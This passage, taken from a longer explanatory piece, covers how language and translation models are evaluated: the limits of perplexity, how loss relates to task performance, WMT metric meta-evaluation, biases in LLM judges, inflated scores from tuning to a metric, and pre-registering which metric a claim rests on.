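- the model is a decoder-only Transformer, the usual design for large language models, and represents the positions of tokens in a way that meets a technical condition, as most current models do;
- it always outputs the most probable symbol;
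- there is some endless string whose every opening stretch it copies correctly, with at least a fixed confidence at each digit.

For every sufficiently long opening stretch of the first string, the model then miscopies another string of the same length, with a perplexity almost as low as its confidence on the first string allows. If the model is completely certain about the first string, its perplexity on the miscopied strings approaches 1 as they get longer.

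The proof starts from a 2025 result by Pasten and colleagues that changing a small enough share of such a model's input barely changes its output probabilities. Flipping one digit in a very long string is such a change, so the model still outputs the original string and gets the flipped digit wrong. This error adds only a limited amount to the total negative log-likelihood (NLL), so its effect on the average approaches zero as the string gets longer.

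For example, suppose a model flips exactly one digit when it copies a string, whatever the string's length. If it gives the correct digit a probability of 0.001 at that position and 0.999 at every other, its perplexity is 2.00 for a string of 10 digits, 1.07 for 100 and 1.01 for 1,000.

The researchers tested this in practice by asking Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, to copy strings made up only of 0s and strings of 0s ending in a single 1. As the strings got longer, the model's probabilities for the two kinds became more alike, and its chance of copying the final 1 correctly collapsed. The two perplexities also moved closer together. The results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes miscounted and predicted the end of its answer too early. The same pattern was clearer in a small Transformer that they trained only to copy.

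The theorem proves only that such strings exist. They may be rare, or too long to fit in a real model's context. Each bad copy has only one wrong digit. An error that small may be harmless in an essay but ruinous in a password or bank account number, so evaluators should check for exact correctness wherever a single error matters.

### Which tokens the average should include

The copying result depends on averaging. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already argued that averaging over all tokens is why perplexity showed almost no correlation with how well models use long documents.

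In one test, Fang and colleagues asked a model to find a number in a long list. The correct answer is a full sentence that mostly repeats the question, so only the number requires the model to have read the list. They found that perplexity on the number tracked accuracy closely, whereas perplexity on the rest of the answer was almost unrelated to it.

Ordinary text doesn't come with such labels, so they devised a way to find the important tokens. A strong model predicts each token twice, once with the whole preceding text and once with only a short stretch of it, such as the last 64 tokens. The difference between the two log-probabilities shows how much the distant text helped:

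$$\text{gain} = \ln P(\text{token} \mid \text{long context}) - \ln P(\text{token} \mid \text{short context})$$

The method keeps tokens with a large gain and drops those that remain hard to predict even with the long context. On the number-finding test, it separated the important tokens from the others with 98.2% accuracy. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens gained more than 2 nats.

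Overall perplexity can hide poor predictions on a small share of important tokens. Suppose the important tokens are the 5% that depend on distant text. Model A has an average NLL of 1.0 nats on these and 2.0 on the rest, and model B has 3.0 and 1.85. B has the lower overall perplexity, 6.7 against 7.0, but its perplexity on the important tokens is 20, against 2.7 for A.

LongPPL, the perplexity of only the selected tokens, had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks. This is good evidence that log-probability can be a valid measure on the right tokens. Veličković and colleagues agree that LongPPL might avoid the smoothing in their copying result. But it can't remove the problem of overconfidence, because an overconfident model gets a bad perplexity even on a single important token.

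The right choice of tokens also depends on the task. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compares ways of writing out the steps of a solution. These texts are much shorter than the documents in LongBench. Ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82 in this comparison, while two versions of LongPPL had 0.60 and 0.62. The paper suggests that a correction for long contexts helps little when the whole text fits in a short context.

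The same problem occurs with speech models. According to *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (2026), other measures match listeners' ratings more closely than perplexity over all tokens does. Under those measures, the models rank differently and the gap between the best one and human speech is much smaller.

### When loss predicts task performance

Despite these failures, there is strong evidence that a lower loss usually means a more capable model when little else differs. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained many models of one design, with 14 million to 600 million parameters, on text from one collection. Some models saw each document once, some saw the same documents many times, and some also trained on machine-written paraphrases.

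Qin and colleagues then compared bits per byte on held-out documents with two measures of performance. The first was average accuracy on five tests, including reading comprehension. The second was bits per byte on the correct answers to harder problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where models this small can do little better than guess. For both measures, all the models fell on a single curve regardless of how they were trained, so one could have predicted a model's results from its loss alone.

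The second measure is a kind of loss, so its agreement with loss is less surprising than the result for accuracy. The models were also tiny by current standards. Even so, the result fits the earlier claim in *Small-Scale Experiments* that models with equal loss have equal capabilities when trained on the same data.

The link between loss and test results is much weaker across models from different developers. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 models from six families by their loss on ordinary web text and by their results on six hard tests of mathematics, science and programming. The average rank correlation was only 0.36. They got 0.81 by combining several statistics of the models' predictions on worked solutions to the test problems, such as how often the next token of the solution was among a model's top guesses.

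Several differences between the models could have weakened the link. All 18 had received further training in reasoning, which can improve problem-solving without making web pages easier to predict. Different tokenizers may also have distorted the comparison of losses.

The tokenizer can't be the whole explanation, though. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) measured loss per character for various open models, on text from the tasks themselves, and still found that models with equal loss got different results. It also found that models trained with the same amount of computation on different data performed differently, and concluded that forecasts must take the training data into account.

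Forecasting a large model's task results from the losses of small ones is harder still. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed the expected linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. Loss is therefore a sound way to choose between two versions of one model trained on similar data, but it is poorly suited to comparing different companies' finished products.

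### When BLEU and perplexity disagree

A translation system is also a language model, since it gives a probability to each possible translation of a source sentence. Researchers can therefore score it with both BLEU and perplexity, and one score can improve while the other gets worse. *Data Diversification* (Nguyen, Joty and colleagues, 2019) reports this for all five translation tasks on which it compares the two.

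One translation method creates extra training data. Three models translate the original source sentences into the target language, and three more translate the original target sentences back into the source language. The final model trains on these translations and the original pairs. On every task, it had worse perplexity on held-out translations than the baseline but a better BLEU score.

| Task | BLEU, baseline | BLEU, extra data |
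|---|---|---|
| English to German, news | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| English to German, talks | 28.6 | 30.6 |
| German to English, talks | 34.7 | 37.0 |
| English to French, talks | 44.0 | 45.5 |
| French to English, talks | 43.3 | 45.0 |

Both results can be true because perplexity depends on the probability the model gives to the words of the reference, while BLEU depends only on the translation the model outputs. Suppose the next word in the reference is "mat". The baseline gives "mat" a probability of 0.40 and "hat" 0.45, so it outputs "hat". The new model gives "mat" 0.35 and "hat" 0.30, and spreads the rest over many other words, so it outputs "mat". The perplexity for that word rises from 2.50 to 2.86, even though the new model outputs the correct word and the baseline doesn't.

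The extra data makes such a shift plausible. Before duplicates were removed, three in seven target sentences in the new training set were machine translations. A model trained on them will probably assign lower likelihood to the particular wording of human translators, which raises its perplexity on human references. Its top-ranked output may still improve, because it has learned from several models whose mistakes partly cancel out. Nguyen and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of seven separate models raised BLEU by almost as much, which supports this explanation.

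The BLEU gain could be misleading. A model trained on machine translations might pick up their literal style, and literal translations score higher against ordinary references, as the test with paraphrased German references showed. Nguyen and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. The gain was still 1.9 points on English–German sentences originally written in German and translated into English, where the references are original German text and should not favour a literal style.

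The comparison is also between two versions of the same design, where BLEU agrees with human judges relatively often, so the translations probably did improve. Someone who wanted the model's probabilities, for example to estimate how likely a given human translation is, would still have had reason to prefer the baseline.

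## How researchers choose which metric to report

The translation model with extra training data had a better BLEU score but a worse perplexity than its baseline, so a researcher could make it look better or worse by choosing which number to report. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a metric that fits their claim. If they claim that the translations improved, they need evidence about the translations, which perplexity doesn't provide.

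### Matching the measure to the claim

| Claim | Direct evidence | Cheaper substitute |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts text better | Total NLL or bits per byte on the same held-out text | None needed |
| The translations are better | Ratings by professional translators | A learned metric or an LLM judge |
| The code works | Unit tests | BLEU against a reference program |
| The answers are useful | What users achieve with them, or users' blind choices between answers | An LLM judge |
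| The results can be compared with older papers | The old metric with the old settings | None |

A unit test runs a piece of code on an input with a known right answer. Suppose the reference program for averaging a list of prices is `return sum(prices) / len(prices)`, and a model writes `return sum(prices) * len(prices)`. If each name and symbol counts as one token, the model's program scores 65.8 BLEU. The correct alternative `return mean(prices)` scores 0, because it shares no run of four tokens with the reference. A unit test with the prices 2, 4 and 6 exposes the error, because the correct average is 4 and the model's program returns 36.

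Unit tests can miss errors too. If a test uses a single price of 5, the faulty program correctly returns 5 because multiplying by one gives the same result as dividing by one.

Translations and open-ended answers have no equivalent of a unit test, so human judgement is usually the most direct way to test a claim about their quality. Because human judgement is slow and expensive, researchers often substitute a cheaper measure. They then need to know how closely its scores match human judgements on similar material, which is what meta-evaluation measures.

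The last row of the table justifies reporting a BLEU score, but it is a weak reason to base a claim on that score. Readers can use BLEU to compare a new system with ten years of earlier results, while the evidence that the new system is better comes from another column of the same table.

### How researchers test a metric against human ratings

At the system level, researchers ask whether a metric ranks whole systems as people do. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) traces how the method changed. Researchers first used the Pearson correlation, which a few very bad systems can inflate, and then pairwise accuracy. Since 2024 WMT has used soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which also takes account of how certain each ranking is:

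$$\text{SPA} = \text{average over all pairs of } \left(1 - \left|\,p_{\text{human}} - p_{\text{metric}}\right|\right)$$

Each p is the p-value of a one-sided test of whether the first system is better than the second. Suppose p is 0.45 for the human ratings and 0.55 for the metric. Neither result is strong evidence that one system is better, but they favor opposite systems, so pairwise accuracy counts an error, while SPA gives a credit of 0.90. If p is 0.02 for the human ratings and 0.98 for the metric, the two results are strong evidence for opposite conclusions, and SPA gives a credit of only 0.04.

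Segment-level evaluation tests whether a metric gives the better of two translations of the same passage a higher score. WMT doesn't compare translations of different passages, because a metric could then do well just by giving lower scores to passages that are hard to translate.

A metric can lose accuracy on pairs of translations that a judge scores equally. Suppose a judge gives three translations 90, 90 and 60, and a metric gives them 0.82, 0.80 and 0.70. The metric gets two of the three pairs right but misses the tie. WMT therefore treats metric differences below some threshold as ties, and sets each metric's threshold at the value that gives it the highest accuracy. In this example, the metric gets all three pairs right with any threshold between 0.02 and 0.10.

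### The results of WMT25

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 test. The test covered 16 language pairs, from Czech–German to English–Maasai, and 48 automatic raters, which are programs of any kind that score translations. This table shows some of the averages over the 14 pairs that had reference translations.

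| Automatic rater | Type | System level (SPA) | Segment level (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge that reasons and sees the reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity of meaning to the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Character overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of meaning to the reference | 0.770 | 0.553 |
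| BLEU | Word overlap | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | Learned metric | 0.709 | 0.539 |

(YiSi-1 and BERTScore match words through the numerical representations that a neural network gives them in context, so "meddling" can partly match "interfering".)

LLM judges took the top places at the system level. At the segment level, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore filled the top three groups, ahead of every learned metric and LLM judge. Each group contains raters that the significance test did not separate. BLEU was in the sixth group at both levels, above COMET-22, the learned metric that many researchers had adopted to replace BLEU.

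Lavie and colleagues call the segment-level result surprising and say it needs more analysis. They had chosen harder source texts than in earlier years, with fewer, longer segments and a wider range of languages, any of which could have contributed. They also checked whether SPA was responsible for the older metrics' strong system-level results, but plain pairwise accuracy gave almost the same figures, including 0.767 for BLEU.

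The older metrics depend heavily on good references. In five language pairs, judges put the human reference alone in the top group, but in three others they ranked it well below the best systems. BLEU's system-level agreement was 0.15 lower in those three pairs than in the other five, and chrF and YiSi-1 fell by about as much. Several LLM judges that never see the reference did better in the three pairs than in the five. A researcher with low-quality references should therefore trust BLEU less than the table suggests.

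### Baselines for metrics

Metrics need baselines as much as systems do. WMT25 included two sentinel metrics, which are learned metrics that lack information needed to judge a translation. One takes only the source text as input, and the other takes only the translation. If either does well, the test rewards something other than the ability to judge translations.

| Automatic rater | System level | Segment level |
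|---|---|---|
| Sentinel that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel that sees only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 |
| CometKiwi-22, which sees both | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| UvA-MT, average token likelihood | 0.466 | 0.464 |

CometKiwi-22 and UvA-MT did worse at both the system and segment levels than the sentinel that does not use the source, although Lavie and colleagues note with approval that the sentinels rank low. UvA-MT is closely related to perplexity because its score is the average likelihood that a language model gives to the translation. GPT-4.1 ranked first at the system level but was slightly behind the same sentinel at the segment level.

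The source-only sentinel helps explain the LLM judges' poor segment-level results. It gives every translation of a passage the same score, so it is right about a pair only when the human ratings are tied. Its accuracy of 0.193 implies that about 19% of pairs were tied. Picking the better translation at random, with no ties allowed, would be right for half of the remaining 81%, or about 40% of all pairs.

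Claude 4 got 35%. It ranked whole systems well, so it is unlikely to have ordered single translations worse than chance. More likely, it often gave two translations the same score, as would happen if it tended to output round numbers. WMT's procedure can turn a small difference into a tie but can't break a tie. This is a guess, and it doesn't apply to learned metrics such as COMET-22, whose scores are rarely identical.

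A second human rating can serve as the other reference point. At WMT25, two people rated each translation for most language pairs. The second set of ratings arrived too late for a full comparison, but Lavie and colleagues used it in one test of how well each rater could spot disastrous translations, defined as those the first person had scored below 10 out of 100. Many of these were in the wrong dialect or script. The table gives F1 scores, which are high only if a rater finds most of the failures and raises few false alarms.

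| Rater | Egyptian Arabic | Serbian | Icelandic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second person | 98% | 86% | 46% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 74% | 54% | 15% |
| chrF | 80% | 17% | 41% | 9% |
| Sentinel that sees only the source | 76% | 8% | 26% | 13% |

GPT-4.1 scored higher for Arabic (84%) than for Serbian (74%), but it did better for Serbian relative to the baselines. The sentinel, which rates translations without seeing them, could get 76% for Arabic because so many of the translations were disastrous. On a scale from the sentinel's score to the second human rater's, GPT-4.1 covers 36% of the distance for Arabic and 85% for Serbian. The Russian results can't be used to judge the metrics, because the second rater did no better than the sentinel.

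### WMT26: contrastive ratings and edited references

WMT changed both the human ratings and the references in 2026. In earlier years, a judge usually saw one translation at a time. In contrastive error span annotation (cESA), the judge sees several translations of the same document side by side, marks minor and major errors in each, and gives each a score from 0 to 100. Seeing an error in one translation can help the judge notice the same error in another, and the judge has to read the source only once.

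In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested the method on ten English–Japanese translations of 97 passages, including one by a human translator.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per translation | Average gap between two judges' scores | Stability of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 0.802 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 0.813 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 0.797 |

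(Stability is how closely a ranking from part of the ratings matches the ranking from all of them.)

Showing judges three translations at a time worked best and took 31% less time. The gains in quality were modest, and judges who rated the same translation twice were no more consistent with themselves than before. Zouhar and colleagues also found that a translation's position on the screen hardly affected its score, and that appearing next to a stronger translation lowered the score very little.

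WMT (2026) announced that it would stop using automatic metrics to decide which systems people rate. In 2025, the automatic filter had let through systems that wrote in the wrong language or script. For 2026, WMT planned to have people rate every system except obviously broken ones, using its own sampling scheme to give weaker systems fewer and fewer ratings as the results came in.

Translators previously wrote the references from scratch. For the evaluation task, WMT instead planned to use references that people made by correcting machine output, or that a program generated and selected. The Czech–Ukrainian test set had no references. WMT's test set labels each reference as human, post-edited or "pseudo". A corrected machine translation tends to keep much of the original system's wording, so BLEU may favour that system and others like it. A BLEU score from such a test set isn't comparable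 with one from 2025, even for the same language pair.

The results came out in October 2026. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report by the Tencent Hunyuan Team, reproduces part of the official table, which covers eight high-priority language pairs.

| Automatic rater | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
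| spBLEU | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

(spBLEU is BLEU with a tokenizer that cuts text of any language into pieces of words.)

The LLM judges now lead at both the segment and system levels, so the odd segment-level result of 2025 did not recur. WMT had replaced its segment-level accuracy with a correlation between score differences, which doesn't require a rater to get ties exactly right. This is consistent with ties explaining the 2025 result but doesn't prove it, because the judges, languages, references and models had also changed. At the system level, the best LLM judge led spBLEU by only 0.039.

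### Human ratings also depend on the method

Meta-evaluation uses human ratings as the ground truth, but the ratings depend on who gives them and how. In the cESA trial, the same weak system averaged 58.0 when judges saw one translation at a time and 68.7 when they saw two. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in three of the four settings and second in the other.

Who marks the errors matters even more. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2025) had highly skilled professional translators mark errors under a more careful procedure. The professionals found 90% of the errors that WMT's judges had marked, but the judges had marked only 21% of the errors the professionals found. Two automatic error detectors found 81–85% of the judges' errors and 33–44% of the professionals'. A developer who saw only the 81–85% range would think the detectors missed few errors.

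Thresholds may also fail to carry over from one method to another. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) built an LLM judge for a new WMT26 task, picking out translations with no errors. They had to choose the cut-off score before any large set of cESA ratings existed, so they preferred prompts whose accuracy stayed about the same over a range of cut-offs to prompts with a higher but narrower peak. This is a sensible precaution for anyone who tunes a metric on last year's ratings.

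### What the newer metrics cost

A COMET score of 0.85 has no more absolute meaning than a BLEU score of 31. This is also true of scores from LLM judges, even when the prompt defines the scale. WMT25 used the same prompt for 12 LLM judges, and Lavie and colleagues calculated how far apart two systems' scores had to be for an 80% chance that human ratings would also differ significantly. The required difference was 6.1 points for GPT-4.1, 1.9 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.37 for Llama 4 Maverick. A two-point gain therefore meets the threshold for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick but not for GPT-4.1.

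Some developers have abandoned absolute scores. *PEAR* (Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post, 2026) presents a learned metric that takes two translations of the same source and predicts only which is better and by how much. Its score can't be read without a comparison, but researchers still need to choose a good baseline as the second translation.

#### Systems that gain by tuning to the metric

Many translation systems now generate several candidate translations and keep the one that a metric scores highest, or train with the metric's score as a reward. The resulting gain in score partly reflects better translations, but it also comes from favoring translations that the metric overrates.

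Suppose a metric's score is the true quality plus a random error, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A system that draws ten candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one gains about 2.2 points on the metric. Half of that gain is higher true quality, and the other half is favourable error.

This happened on a large scale at WMT25. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic scores might favour systems that re-rank their output in this way. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in that ranking for all but one language pair. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that human judges then placed it considerably below the best systems.

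Tuning also distorts the comparison between BLEU and COMET-22. Lavie and colleagues repeated their system-level test using only translation systems unlikely to have been tuned to a metric, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |

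COMET-22's deficit against BLEU disappears. BLEU did well in 2025 partly because hardly anyone optimises for it any more, and it would lose that advantage if developers optimised for it again. Lavie and colleagues advise against evaluating a system with any metric used in its training.

The same problem now arises with LLM judges. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, generated a pool of translations for each passage, used language models to compare them in pairs in a round robin, and took the winner as the output. This may well produce better translations, but an evaluation by the same judge, or a closely related one, would partly measure how well the system had matched that judge's preferences.

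#### Biases and versions of LLM judges

A judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first. Researchers can run each comparison in both orders and average the results. Proietti and colleagues build a similar correction into training, with a term that encourages the predicted difference to change sign when the translations are swapped.

An LLM judge may also favour text from its own model family. *Hy-MT3* scores translation systems with TransRubric, a tool that averages the scores of two LLM judges, one of which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also ranks first among the systems tested, with a score of 94.1. It ranks fourth under a different tool that uses a judge from OpenAI. Self-preference could explain the difference, but the two tools also use different instructions. The evidence for self-preference isn't strong, because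 the model gains little from judging itself when reasoning is switched off.

Tencent's report also gives evidence for LLM judges. Ten English-language specialists and TransRubric scored 651 translations between Chinese and English. TransRubric's scores for the same translation had a standard deviation of 3.3 points over ten runs, compared with 15.6 across the ten specialists. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares one judge's repeated scores with the scores of ten different people, and a judge can repeat the same mistake every time.

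The accuracy figures are more informative. TransRubric agreed with an expert-revised standard on 59.9% of pairs, and the average person agreed with it on 54.7%. The standard came from those people's scores, so if anything the test favoured them. Both figures are close to 50%, which shows how hard it is to rank two good translations of the same passage.

Some metrics cost much more to run than others. BLEU can score a test set on a laptop, whereas Garland and Berger's system, though designed to be cheap, took 68 million input tokens and 11 million output tokens to score the WMT26 test set.

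LLM judges also change, which is their least visible drawback. None of the 12 models that WMT used as judges in 2025 was on its list of planned baselines for 2026, which included Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. BLEU, chrF and COMET-22 were on both lists. If a company withdraws a model, nobody can use it to score new systems, so they can't be compared with the scores already published.

A judge with downloadable weights avoids this, because researchers can store a copy. Such judges may now be good enough. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the organisers' findings with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

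### Ranking metrics by the human work they save

Researchers don't have to choose between a metric and human ratings. They can have people rate some of the outputs, run the metric on all of them, and use the rated ones to correct the metric:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{mean metric score on all outputs} + \text{mean (human} - \text{metric) on the rated outputs}$$

Suppose an LLM judge gives a system an average score of 80 on 1,000 passages. People also rated 100 of those passages, and their scores average 3 points below the judge's. Subtracting 3 from 80 gives an estimate of 77 for the average human score on all 1,000. This correction removes the judge's general leniency, so the judge can be biased as long as its scores rise and fall with the human scores.

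*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) ranks metrics by how useful they are in prediction-powered estimates, which combine human ratings with metric scores. If researchers have plenty of metric scores and scale them suitably, the metric reduces the number of human ratings they need for the same precision by a fraction of about r², where r is the correlation between metric and human scores.

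| Correlation with human scores | Human ratings saved |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 64% |

This expresses a metric's quality in a unit that a budget holder can use. It also shows that a correlation of 0.3, which many papers would call a positive result, has almost no value here.

The ranking of metrics depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. The source-only sentinel could reduce the number of human ratings needed to estimate one system's average, because it predicts which passages are hard and so will score low. It wouldn't help compare two systems on the same passages, since it gives both the same score. For comparisons, a metric is useful if the differences between the systems' metric scores correlate with the differences between their human ratings.

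### Choosing a metric after seeing the results

Suppose a new system is no better than its baseline, and its developers test it with ten metrics. Each metric has a 5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck. If the metrics are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.40$$

A paper that reports only the metric on which its system won looks the same as one that chose that metric beforehand. Using ten metrics on three test sets gives 30 chances of a false win, and the probability of at least one rises to 79%.

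Real metrics aren't independent, and BLEU and spBLEU nearly always move together. If each of ten such metrics has a 5% chance of showing a significant gain by luck, the chance that at least one does is between 5% and 40%. Agreement among all ten adds little evidence, because similar metrics are usually wrong in the same cases.

To avoid false wins from testing many metrics, developers can name one metric in advance as the basis for their claim and report all the others beside it, whatever the results. Or they can set a stricter significance threshold for each metric. With a threshold of 0.5% instead of 5%, ten independent metrics have a 4.9% chance of producing at least one false win. A stricter threshold also makes real improvements harder to detect, so naming a single metric in advance is usually better when one clearly fits the claim.

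Shared tasks enforce some of this discipline. Entrants to the WMT26 metric test had to submit their scores by 2 August, before the human ratings were complete, and could enter at most two versions. Tencent's report gives TransRubric an average of 0.832 across the two levels, against 0.830 for the best official entry, but Tencent made that comparison after the official results were out. Even without deliberate selection, a lead of 0.002 in such a comparison is no evidence that TransRubric is better.

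Researchers are starting to pre-register studies of metrics themselves, recording their plans before they have results. One example in the WMT26 programme is Maksim Silchenko's audit of how metrics treat omissions and additions.

### A worked choice for a summarisation system

Suppose a publisher wants to replace the program that summarises its news articles. The publisher has 1,000 test articles, each with one summary written by an editor. The claim to test is that editors will find the new program's summaries more accurate and complete than the current ones.

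ROUGE, the standard overlap measure for summaries, is a poor basis for this claim. Two editors may pick different facts from the same article, and a score based on one reference can reward only one selection. The publisher has used ROUGE for years, so it keeps the score for continuity, but it bases the claim on editors' ratings from 0 to 100. Before anyone runs the new system on the test articles, the team writes down the following plan.

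| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Main measure | Mean difference between editors' ratings of the new and the present summaries |
| Rival baseline | The present program, with the same length limit and equal time for tuning |
| Cheap baseline | The first three sentences of the article |
| Human comparison | The editor's own summary |
| Human sample | 200 articles, drawn at random |
| Test | Paired bootstrap over articles, at the 5% level |
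| Smallest worthwhile gain | 5 points |
| Secondary measures | ROUGE and one LLM judge, reported whatever they show |

In a small pilot, the difference in score between two summaries of the same article had a standard deviation of 25 points. Using the sample-size formula for detecting a difference, an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points requires 7.8 × 25²/5², or 195 articles.

Each screen shows three unlabelled summaries in random order. One is from the new program and one is from the current program. The third is the editor's summary for half of the articles and the article's opening sentences for the other half. This provides both a human comparison and a simple baseline without adding a fourth summary. Nobody rates an article whose reference they wrote.

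The LLM judge is a model with downloadable weights, from a different family than the one that writes the summaries, and the team stores a copy with its prompt. The new system must not have used this judge to choose among drafts. The judge scores all 1,000 articles. If its differences correlate at 0.5 with the editors', combining the two would cut the standard error from 1.8 points to 1.6. That reduction is too small to justify complicating the main test, so the combined estimate stays secondary.

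Suppose the new summaries average 74, the current ones 70, the opening sentences 62 and the editors' own summaries 80. The 4-point gain over the current summaries has a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 7.5. The publisher can report that its editors rated the new summaries higher, and that the gain closes about 40% of the gap between the current program and the editors. But the results don't establish that the gain reaches the 5 points the publisher had set as worthwhile, so it would need a larger sample or a low enough price before replacing the program. If ROUGE had fallen by a point, the publisher would report that too, and its decision would be the same.
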